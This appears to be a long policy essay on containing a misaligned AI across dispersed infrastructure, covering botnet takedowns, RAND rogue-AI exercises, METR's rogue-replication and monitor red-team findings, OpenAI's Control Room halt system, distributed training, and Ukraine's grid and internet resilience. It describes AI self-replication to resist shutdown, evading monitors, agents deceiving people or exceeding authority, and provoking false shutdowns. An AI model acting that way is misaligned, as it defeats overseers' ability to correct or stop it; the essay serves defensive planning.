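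Large organizations have also tended to get the best defensive tools first. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for a general release, it shared the model with a small group of trusted organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). Small owners can benefit when these companies find and fix flaws in widely used products. A small waterworks would receive automatic updates without any effort, but it would still need someone to install the others.

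## Dispersed computing and the difficulty of shutting an AI down

A misaligned AI is software, so it needs computers, electricity and usually a network. A company can switch off every copy if they all run on its machines, but if the copies are spread across thousands of machines with separate owners, defenders have to find all the copies, or enough that the rest cannot recover. Dispersed computing therefore mainly affects how hard an AI is to remove.

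### Why a partial clean-up may not last

Suppose copies of an AI run on 10,000 machines, each in contact with about four others chosen at random. Defenders clearing machines at random would have to clear 75 percent of them to break the network into small, disconnected groups. If they cleared 60 percent, about 64 percent of the 4,000 remaining copies would still be in one connected group.

Breaking up the network would make it harder for the copies to coordinate, but each could still act alone, and a single copy may be enough to start again. Defenders then have to remove copies faster than the AI makes new ones. If each copy becomes *R* copies between one round of cleaning and the next, and each round removes a fraction *f* of them, then every round multiplies the number of copies by

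*R*(1 − *f*).

If *R* is 3, copies triple between removals, so removing 60 percent each time still lets the number grow by a fifth per round. Removing 90 percent each time cuts the number to three tenths of its previous size each round, and after eight rounds 10,000 copies would be down to less than one on average. If removals stopped after the first 90 percent cut, the remaining 1,000 copies would grow to 9,000 after tripling twice.

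Repeated partial clean-ups can therefore succeed, but the formula overstates their effect. The fraction removed would probably fall over time, because the machines left after each round are the ones whose owners did not respond. The formula also overstates the AI's growth by setting no limit on it, although every copy needs a machine that can run it.

### Botnets with and without a center

Police have years of experience with software that runs on other people's computers without permission. Criminals use such software to remotely control groups of hijacked computers, called botnets. The computers in a centralized botnet take their instructions from a set of servers. In a peer-to-peer botnet, they pass instructions to one another, so there may be no server that police could shut down to stop the botnet.

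The Emotet botnet was centralized. In January 2021, Europol announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of its infrastructure, including several hundred servers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over about the previous nine months. Police used the servers to reach those computers, and in April an update from German investigators removed Emotet from them. But Emotet returned that November with help from another botnet.

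The FBI estimated that Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet used to steal money from bank accounts, contained between 500,000 and a million computers. In June 2014, investigators from many countries worked with private security companies to disrupt it. About six weeks later, the Justice Department reported that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with a court-authorized replacement server. The criminals had lost control of those computers, although the total number infected had fallen by only 31 percent. A new version of the program appeared that July.

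A 2013 survey by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues covered the 11 peer-to-peer botnets active at the time, some of which had more than a million computers. It found that many were far more resilient to takedown than centralized botnets because they had no single point of failure. But they also had weaknesses that defenders could use to map and disrupt them.

Most of the benefit in the Gameover Zeus case came from cutting the criminals off from the infected computers, because the program did little harm without instructions. A misaligned AI may need no instructions, so each copy left on a neglected machine could remain dangerous. There would also be nobody to arrest. However, a powerful AI model is too large to run on almost any home computer, as a botnet program can.

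### Shutting down the internet

Six decades after Baran's work on networks that could survive an attack, another RAND researcher considered how to stop an AI that uses such a network. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

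He assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. The AI might also be built into important systems and able to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in any useful amount of time, because its connections are too numerous, varied and widely spread. A partial shutdown might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But it would probably require cooperation from many organizations, some abroad, and a very capable AI might find other ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organize its removal without the internet.

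Shutting down the internet would severely harm people. Industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military all use it, and Vermeer expects massive economic damage if it stopped without preparation. Plans for running essential services during a deliberate shutdown would reduce that damage, and so make a shutdown easier to consider.

Vermeer also examines two other measures. The first is to damage electronics with pulses from nuclear explosions in space. He finds this highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, because buildings would shield much of the equipment, power grids could suffer badly, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. The second is to release specialized AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computers or remove it from them. He considers this more likely to work, but speculative. A tool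 independent enough to beat the rogue AI might also escape human control.

Each drastic measure has to hurt the AI more than it hurts the people fighting it, which is hard when both depend on the same infrastructure. If people lost their power and communications while the AI could recover from backups, the measure would help the AI.

The paper is a preliminary analysis, and much of its pessimism follows from assuming that the AI has already spread worldwide. Vermeer left out local measures such as separating networks or cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they would probably be better when authorities can identify specific targets. He also argues that countries that plan together before a crisis could respond quickly at many local, regional and national levels. This decentralized response seems more promising than one country trying to disconnect everyone.

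### Knowing what to switch off

People can coordinate a response only if they recognize what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a rogue AI. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Vermeer co-wrote *Infinite Potential*, so the two publications are not independent.

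The players first learned of a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that it had come from uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world for unknown reasons. The agents controlled some physical systems, including robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

The participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack, so a government that misidentified the attacker at the start could waste its best chance to contain the AI or provoke a country that had done nothing. Many participants thought an AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible to counter.

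They wanted a way to analyze AI models and attacks quickly, and noted that most people who could do this worked for private companies. They also wanted infrastructure that could withstand the attack, with secure communications and backup systems. They lacked a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the country had not done the thinking needed to write one.

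Dispersed ownership makes such a plan harder to carry out. Smith and colleagues report that the government would have a limited view of the AI's behavior and would need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks. The missing fault records after the Iberian blackout show that some owners may not have that information.

The exercise is good evidence of what informed people believed they would need, but it is not evidence that an AI could spread so far, since the scenario was built on that premise.

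Interest in preparing for such incidents has since grown. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and that governments help protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Keeping the weights from spreading also limits how many places would need to be searched. On September 30, 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on defending the country against attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stresses that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. Painter is the president of METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

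### Whether an AI could keep itself running

METR has studied this possibility for several years. In November 2024, it published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes. Vermeer cites it for the scenario of an AI that copies itself around the world and coordinates the copies. METR has since defined rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down.

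In late 2025, METR judged it very unlikely that OpenAI's models would reach this point within six months if progress stayed on trend. It estimated that the company's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. On an aggressive projection, that would rise to about 13.5 hours by April 2026. METR thought even 20 hours would be too little, because an AI on its own would have to work reliably while fraud investigators and police tried to stop it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. The forecast has since expired.

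The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that loss of control would require systems to combine several abilities in sequence, over a long time and in real-world conditions. It judged that systems at the time could not do this.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* followed in May 2026. Its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR uses "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that operates without people knowing about it or allowing it. According to the summary of the findings in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that the companies' own agents could have launched a very small one, and that they might have had a reason to. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

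The agents were strongest on tasks where success is easy to verify, completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which matter more to an AI that people are trying to remove. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

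METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Because monitors can usually read an AI's reasoning, METR concluded that doing the same would be very hard for current models.

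These findings concern agents on a company's own machines, where one organization can investigate every computer and switch it off. They are therefore reassuring about centralized computing but are much weaker evidence about an AI spread across computers with thousands of owners. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-copying in general and finds that their results conflict and that neither shows an AI sustaining self-copying without human help under realistic conditions.

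Both of those studies date from 2025, and METR expected its May conclusion to weaken, warning that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities were also getting harder to measure. The limits METR found in May might no longer hold.

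### Large computing sites as a means of control

The hardware that powerful models need is a more durable limit on where an AI can run. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. A home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 2 percent of it. Holding the whole model would take at least 13 specialized AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take more memory. Training takes far more hardware. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on more than 16,000 such chips.

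Sites with thousands of these chips are few and expensive, and their heavy electricity use makes them hard to conceal. A utility, an owner or a government can switch one off. Vermeer argues that defenders could give whole data centers to the AI tools they use against a rogue AI, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power among scattered devices whose owners were trying to remove it.

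OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to track and stop the jobs its models run across its research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, separate AI monitors examine the models' reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause a job themselves. Once someone marks a job to stop, the computers refuse its next request for output. Most of the 35 seconds is spent waiting for stored permissions to expire, and OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

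If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it works again, so an AI could not keep running simply by disabling it. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models and that the company is extending it to other research. Models that serve customers run on a separate system with its own means of shutdown.

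A halt within 35 seconds is useful only if someone notices the problem, and one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. Control Room also cannot stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, so it depends on keeping the weights inside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats Control Room as one part of a wider defense, along with isolated environments for models under research and close monitoring of the models staff use.

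Refusing every request after a fault is a sensible rule for research, where a stopped job wastes time and money. If 300 water companies rely on a model, the same rule could let a single fault disrupt all of them at once.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advocates halting the development of superhuman AI. Its paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures governments would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, such as tracking where AI chips are, gathering them in a few registered data centers, overseeing chip factories, monitoring what the chips do, and preventing model weights from spreading. These measures are mainly meant to enforce an agreement among governments, but they would also make it easier to find and stop an AI that had escaped its developer.

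Such a program would deliberately centralize the computing behind AI, which conflicts with Buterin's worry about concentrated human power. Whoever could stop every large model could also decide who was allowed to run one. The program would also have to be in place before an AI spread, because registering chips afterward would be much harder and governments would not know which reports they could trust.

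### How far training and running can spread

Controlling AI through large computing sites would fail if scattered machines could do the same work. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly, over fast connections inside one building, but researchers have found ways to exchange results less often. In a 2023 test with eight groups of machines, a Google DeepMind team showed that a method called DiLoCo performed as well as constant exchange while communicating 500 times less.

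The company Prime Intellect used a version of this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Thirty separate contributors supplied computers on three continents. This showed that dispersed training works over ordinary internet connections, but no more than 14 computers took part at a time, and each was a server with eight specialized AI chips, the kind of equipment found in data centers.

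Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Llama 3.1, released the same year as INTELLECT-1, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 600 times as much computation. Both centralized and dispersed projects have grown since 2024, so that ratio is out of date, but it gives a rough idea of how far dispersed training was behind centralized training at the time.

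A misaligned AI may not need to train a new model, however, if it can run the one it has. A model runs its layers one after another for each token, so when the layers are on different computers, the delays between them add up. Petals, a research system described by Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues in 2022, split a model with 176 billion parameters among consumer graphics cards connected over the internet and produced about one token per second. At that speed, a task that needed a million tokens in sequence would take more than 11 days. Newer models and methods are faster, but delays are still longer between distant computers than between computers in the same building.

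An AI could also be dispersed if many organizations each ran a complete copy on their own hardware. This already happens, without any hacking, when companies run a published model themselves. A large model could still run only on suitable servers, whose owners are far easier to find than the owners of infected home computers.

Small models can run almost anywhere, and they keep improving. If a model that fits on one ordinary computer became capable enough to be dangerous, closing large sites would do little to contain it. Until then, dispersal makes an AI slower or less capable, and authorities could slow it down considerably by closing the best sites first. How much this would disrupt the public depends on what else the sites do. Shutting down a data center that only trains AI models would have little effect, but shutting down one that also hosts banks and hospitals would take their systems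 offline.

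## Separation, local operation and recovery

Shutting down a data center or a network does less harm if the services that use it can keep running without it for a while. Having many sites and owners doesn't guarantee this. The 300 water companies that share an AI model have separate pumps and staff, but if none of them can run its pumps without the model, removing the model stops all the pumps. Decentralization is most likely to limit a misaligned AI when people can cut a part off from the rest, run it alone and restart it.

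### Five measures and what they cost

| Measure | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (dividing a network into sections with few, guarded connections) | How many systems an intruder in one section can enter | Slower sharing of data, and staff to maintain the boundaries |
| Islanding (running part of a grid or network on its own after cutting it off) | The spread of a failure, and the loss of service in the separated part | Local supplies and controls, and no help from neighbors during the separation |
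| Manual operation | Dependence on the control system | Trained staff who have little to do on most days |
| Spare equipment | How long physical damage lasts | Money and storage for parts that operators may never use |
| Restart from nothing | How long a total collapse lasts | Power stations that can start without outside electricity, clean copies of software, and tests that may interrupt service |

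Suppose a company has 1,000 computers on one network, and an intruder who enters one can reach them all. If the company divides them into ten sections of 100, the intruder reaches only 100 as long as the boundaries hold. If each of the other nine sections has an independent 20 percent chance of letting the intruder in, the company loses 280 computers on average, but the chance of losing all 1,000 is about one in two million. If the same security product guards every section and has a 20 percent chance of a flaw that opens them all, the average loss is still 280, but the chance of losing all 1,000 is 20 percent.

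Segmentation protects less against a model that the operator has installed in every section, because each copy is already inside. It can still hinder communication between the copies.

Spare equipment is cheapest when all sites use the same type, since a stored part can then be used at any of them. But identical equipment shares flaws. Operators may do best to standardize parts that contain no software, such as a transformer's core and windings, and vary the systems that control them. Large transformers can take years to arrive, so operators have to buy spares before they need them. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*, reports that Russia's energy minister listed equipment stockpiles and mobile generators among the country's preparations.

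Operators also need spare copies of their software that an intruder could not have altered. If an operator keeps its only backups on the affected network, it may restore the AI along with the service.

### Restoring a grid by hand

On December 23, 2015, a cyberattack cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US program on the security of industrial equipment. The substations belonged to three distribution companies, and their separate ownership did not stop the attackers from hitting all three together. The number of companies became clear only later, according to SANS, a security training organization, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information.

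Staff traveled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within one to six hours (OT Security Notes (2026)). They also had to switch the control center from automatic to manual operation (CCDCOE, *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*). The security company Dragos attributes the recovery to the operators' experience with ordinary problems such as lightning strikes. But the companies went without automation for almost a year, according to Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*.

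Manual recovery also takes longer as an attack gets larger. If 20 crews can each restore one substation every two hours, they can restore 50 in six hours, but 5,000 would take them about three weeks. An AI with many copies might be able to disable more substations with little extra effort, but the utility could not multiply its crews in the same way.

The crews also need practice. As utilities automate more, fewer of their staff may know how to run the grid without computers. Regular drills could preserve the skill, but they take staff away from other work and may interrupt service.

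### Dispersed power in wartime

Russia's full-scale invasion has tested Ukraine's grid far more severely. In November 2022, a few missile strikes blacked out most of the country. *EnergyNet Explained* (2025) says that protective measures by Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, made the blackout considerably worse. It uses the case to argue for a new kind of grid whose local parts can keep running when the rest fails.

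By June 2026, Ukraine had faced more than 400 missile and drone attacks on its energy infrastructure, including 84 strikes on nuclear, thermal and hydroelectric power plants, according to officials cited in Tech.eu's *Ukraine’s digital resilience is Europe’s warning signal* (2026). The country has responded partly by building smaller generators in more places, which makes each one a less valuable target.

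These generators have not replaced what the country lost. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* (Helme, 2026) reported in September that regional resilience plans for the winter were only 47 percent complete and that Ukraine had a power gap of 300 megawatts. *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (Бондаренко, 2026) reported in November that Ukraine had raised the share of renewable generation by 16 percent, but that even record additions would not be enough for the winter. A former head of Ukrenergo called the program a de facto failure.

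Sixty thousand rooftop solar systems of 5 kilowatts each would have a combined capacity of 300 megawatts, but without batteries they would supply nothing on a winter evening. Spreading generation across many sites reduces how much supply one strike can remove, though the country still needs enough generation at the right time. Many homes also depend on the grid for more than lighting. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes a woman's fears for her mother in Kyiv, whose apartment building depends on electricity.

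This record provides little evidence about whether an AI could enter Ukraine's control systems, since missiles did most of the damage. It is better evidence about recovery than the Iberian blackout is, because the attacks continued while crews made repairs.

### Microgrids in real outages

A microgrid is a small grid with its own generators or batteries that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. Several have worked in emergencies. When storms cut power to the town of Borrego Springs, California, in September 2013, the local utility used a microgrid to restore it within hours to more than 1,000 of roughly 2,800 customers. In October 2019, a California utility shut off power to reduce the risk of wildfires, and the Blue Lake Rancheria tribe ran its microgrid disconnected from the main grid for more than a day. The tribe estimated that about 10,000 people used its services, and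 it gave hotel rooms to patients who needed electric medical equipment.

The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 cut off grid power in Sendai for more than two days, but a microgrid at a university there kept supplying its most important users. Its gas engines stopped at first, so batteries and solar panels powered those users until engineers restarted the engines the next day. The microgrid could operate without the power grid, but its engines still depended on a gas pipeline, which had survived the earthquake.

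All three microgrids helped a limited group of users for a limited time. That may be enough if the users are well chosen. A neighborhood that draws 1 megawatt would empty a 4-megawatt-hour battery in four hours. The same battery would last 40 hours if it supplied only a clinic, water pumps and telephone equipment that together drew 100 kilowatts. Keeping telephones powered also weakens the coupling between the power and communication networks.

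Three successes do not show how often microgrids work during outages, and operators have more reason to publicize successes than failures. None of the three faced an adversary. Many microgrids have digital controllers, and a manufacturer that can reach them over the internet is a hub for all of them, as with rooftop inverters. If a neighborhood can disconnect from the grid but cannot take its controller offline, an AI with access to the manufacturer's systems could still reach it.

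### Ukraine's many internet providers

Ukraine's internet has held up better than many people expected. Aben (2023), in *Internet in Ukraine*, attributes this mainly to its decentralization at several levels and to the people who kept repairing it. The country's market for internet service is one of the least concentrated in the world by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. Ten equal providers would score 0.1, while one provider with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each would score 0.52. Losing one Ukrainian network therefore has a fairly small effect on the country's internet as a whole. Aben (2023), in *The Resilience of the Internet in Ukraine*, adds that the country has many internet exchange points, so networks can connect locally.

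Rohotska (2026), in *Ukraine as a Laboratory of Internet Resilience*, cites an EU estimate that about 25 percent of Ukraine's telecommunications infrastructure had been damaged or destroyed by August 2023. She also draws on interviews with eight internet providers, mostly small and medium-sized. One in the Sumy region said that competitors help one another and share equipment. Another, in Nikopol, sent workers to repair lines where attack drones were flying. Having many providers meant more crews knew their own networks well, but repairs also depended on workers' willingness to take those risks, which network design can't ensure.

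It also helped that Ukraine had gradually reduced its dependence on Russian networks since 2014. A week before the invasion, its parliament allowed organizations to store government and private data abroad. Doing so protected the data from missiles but made Ukraine more dependent on a few large cloud companies. *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* (2024) argues that Ukraine's ability to withstand and recover from attacks mattered, as well as its ability to keep attackers out.

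The most detailed measurements come from Holzbauer's doctoral thesis, *Turning Failure into Knowledge* (2026). From March 2, 2022, Holzbauer's system sent a message to every internet address in Ukraine every two hours and recorded which ones responded. Over three years, internet outages were widespread in the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, and otherwise mostly affected regions near the front. Away from the front, they closely matched power cuts.

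The providers had separate owners and cables but shared a power grid, so a blackout could stop many of them at once. An address also stops responding when the customer's own equipment loses power, so some of the unresponsive addresses may have belonged to homes whose provider was still working.

When Holzbauer studied the Kherson region, 118 networks had internet addresses there. On April 30, 2022, damage to the region's last working long-distance cable disrupted 24 networks. The June 2023 flood from the destroyed Kakhovka dam coincided with disruptions at three providers, although earlier reports had documented only one outage. Maps of who owned the networks would not have shown that they depended on the cable or the dam.

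Other measurements also show that power was the main weakness. Strikes caused an internet outage of about 18 hours in part of Odesa in January 2023 and disruptions of nearly two days in Kharkiv that March, according to CyberScoop. IODA's *How Russia's Recent Attacks on Ukraine's Energy Grid Impacted its Internet Connectivity* (2025) examines five more attacks on the grid between November 2024 and January 2025. After another barrage, Kyiv and other regions had widespread internet outages and emergency blackouts of up to 12 hours (The Record's *Russian missile barrage disrupts internet, customs databases in Ukraine*).

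Ukraine's internet got faster between these attacks. SpeedGeo's *War-Torn Ukraine Boosts Internet Speeds by Over 140%* (2026) analyzed 6.3 million speed tests. From January 2021 to May 2026, average download speeds rose from 17.3 to 42.4 megabits per second on mobile connections and from 27.9 to 71.3 on fixed ones. Speeds fell sharply during the winter attacks. The averages probably understate the disruption, because people without a connection can't run a test.

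Mobile service in Ukraine was much more concentrated than fixed service. In December 2023, a cyberattack shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million mobile customers. Full service took days to return. The many small providers of fixed connections could not replace a mobile network, but they gave some Kyivstar customers another way to communicate.

### Whether the world could be hardened in time

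Ukraine's attackers are human, and its defenders have had years to adapt. In his reply to the "AI 2027" scenario, Buterin considers a far more capable adversary. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning that people should make the world less vulnerable instead of relying on one dominant power to find every threat.

Buterin expects software security to favor defenders eventually. He points to a falling number of bugs per thousand lines in carefully written code, and to better ways to isolate programs from one another. If developers can use AI to find every flaw before release, attackers will have none left to find. He expects some bugs to remain where people cannot say exactly what they want, or where security matters little, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His estimate of the decline in bugs came from an AI-generated survey, so it is weak evidence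 by itself.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, provides stronger evidence that nearly flawless code is possible. Programmers have used it on seL4, the core of a small operating system. *The primary sources of near-term cybersecurity risk* reports that seL4 has about 10,500 lines and cost about $350 to $400 per line, or roughly $4 million in total. The cost grows faster than the size of the program, though AI should make the work cheaper. A proof also can't fix a specification that leaves out something important. Buterin was still advocating AI-assisted verification in May 2026 (Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*).

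The transition could be dangerous even if he is right about where it ends. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* also expects AI to favor defense eventually, after a bumpy 2026 and 2027. It describes an attacker's arsenal as the flaws the attacker has found minus those the defender has also found. If each side independently finds a fraction *x* of all flaws, and defenders repair everything they find, attackers can use a fraction

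*x*(1 − *x*).

When attackers and defenders each find 1 percent of the flaws, attackers can use about 1 percent. When each side finds half, attackers can use 25 percent. The share falls back to about 1 percent only when each side finds 99 percent. Better tools for both sides can therefore reduce security before they improve it, and defenders do even worse if they repair flaws slowly. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) warns that attackers will concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but cannot reliably fix them. It suggests that AI could still help by blocking malicious inputs before they reach such software.

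Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, reposted Buterin's essay with a detailed reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting down attackers where both are possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can make everyone impossible to kill. He also argues that surviving a first attack would not be enough to win. Even if France's power grid and networks could resist a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat the AI's army, which in the scenario consists of robots and drones built by the US and Chinese economies.

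This is a serious objection to hardened infrastructure as a complete defense, but it assumes that the AI already controls most of the world's industry. A misaligned AI without that control would need to enter or damage infrastructure to gain it, and hardening could stop it before then.

They also disagreed about time. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind the leading one would be too far behind to protect anyone. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so six months might not matter much. But the same delays would slow defenders. Buterin acknowledged that governments still do much of their work with pen and paper, but argued that an economy able to cover fields with factories by 2030 could also install defenses quickly.

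Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping the development of superintelligent AI, doubted that people would build the defenses at all. He noted that before cases of psychosis caused by AI appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. Ukraine's experience partly supports his doubt. Its regional plans were less than half complete in September 2026, after more than four years of attacks.

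The defenses might come from a misaligned AI. Davidson suggested asking the AI and human experts separately for the 50 most promising projects, and treating any important omission by the AI as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that experts rarely agree on priorities, so an AI could neglect the projects that threatened it without looking suspicious. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argued that even tools with mathematical proofs might exploit errors in the software that checks the proofs, or in people's understanding of what had been proved. That makes independent checkers small enough for people to examine more valuable than more tools from the same AI.

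### Safeguards that do not depend on outsmarting an AI

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose building defenses on limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Some of these limits are mathematical and others are physical, as when shielding keeps radio signals from leaving a room. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect protection. They want each layer of defense to make the AI use more time, computing or energy, and to increase the chance that someone notices.

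In one example, two people try to exchange a message that an AI wants to read. The more capable the AI is assumed to be, the more precautions they take, such as storing their keys offline, shielding their equipment and adopting stronger encryption. Most encryption relies on problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve, and a very capable AI might find one. So their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once.

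For instance, to send the digit 7 with the key 5, the sender adds them and transmits the last digit of the total, which is 2. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the original digit, even with more computing power, because every digit from 0 to 9 could have produced that 2. But the sender and receiver must deliver and guard a key as long as all their messages combined.

The AI could still persuade somebody to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider this route uncertain and say defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to agree. If the AI has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each of three people, it has a 0.8 percent chance of persuading them all. The chance would be much higher if all three relied on the same AI for advice or saw the same forged evidence.

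A critic of their proposal replied that human attackers had already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached isolated equipment at an Iranian nuclear site. The critic also doubted that governments could protect so much infrastructure before a very capable AI arrived, especially if progress was fast. Stuxnet shows that disconnecting a machine is not enough to protect it while people and equipment still move in and out. It is weaker evidence against layered defenses, which aim to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to detect.

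The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has a related approach for infrastructure. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson argues that operators cannot count on always staying ahead of attackers who use AI. Steffenson says operators should first identify the functions that must not fail, then work out exactly how they deliver them, and finally redesign the equipment so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcomes, which would not require disconnecting everything.

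A spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of what the control software does. An AI that controlled the boiler could still shut it down and leave people without heat, but as long as the valve worked, the AI could not burst the boiler by raising the pressure. The valve also protects against an AI that the operator chose to install, so it is more useful here than better network security.

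Steffenson concedes that companies have strong reasons to stay connected, because digital control is cheap and the value of resilience is hard to measure until a crisis. He argues that a one-time redesign is becoming more competitive as the cost of constant defense rises. His laboratory develops these design methods, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and he gives no cost figures. Mechanical limits are also harder to add to a bank than to a boiler, because a bank's worst failures may consist entirely of wrong data.

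### When to order a shutdown

Some incidents will get past these safeguards. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses for accidents and adversaries. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. Disconnecting them from one another should stop it. But an adversary adapts to each response and may wait for people to relax.

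For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range. For adversaries, he recommends graduated measures. Officials authorize each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He divides both kinds of response into three classes by severity:

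| Class | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and separation of national networks | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

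Class 0 affects at most a single data center. Class 1 does not require shutting down the whole internet, which Vermeer considered impractical, but a partial shutdown might leave copies of the AI running elsewhere. Class 2 could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

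Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails or someone tampers with it. This is safe only if the equipment can run without the connection, as Korkali and colleagues' simulations of the Polish grid showed. A circuit breaker therefore protects a service only if manual operation and local supplies can keep the service running.

After containing an adversary, defenders still have to remove it before they reconnect anything, or it will be able to spread again. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. Cutting off a network for a day may be bearable, but searching thousands of machines could take weeks, so a local service may have to run alone for much longer than in an ordinary outage.

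He also argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown if society can withstand it. Suppose an AI would do 100 units of harm if nobody stopped it, and a shutdown would certainly stop it. If the shutdown would do 40 units of harm, ordering it makes sense only when officials are at least 40 percent sure the threat is real. If food reserves, backup power and manual operation reduced that harm to 5 units, they would need to be only 5 percent sure. Officials could then act earlier, when the AI was in fewer places.

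Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from attempting a takeover, much as Buterin hoped a chance of partial failure would. Deterrence works only on an AI that weighs its chances, and even such an AI might try if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If officials ordered a shutdown every time they became 5 percent sure, about 19 in 20 would be mistakes. Each would do little harm, but people might begin to ignore the orders, and an AI could try to provoke shutdowns to make that happen.

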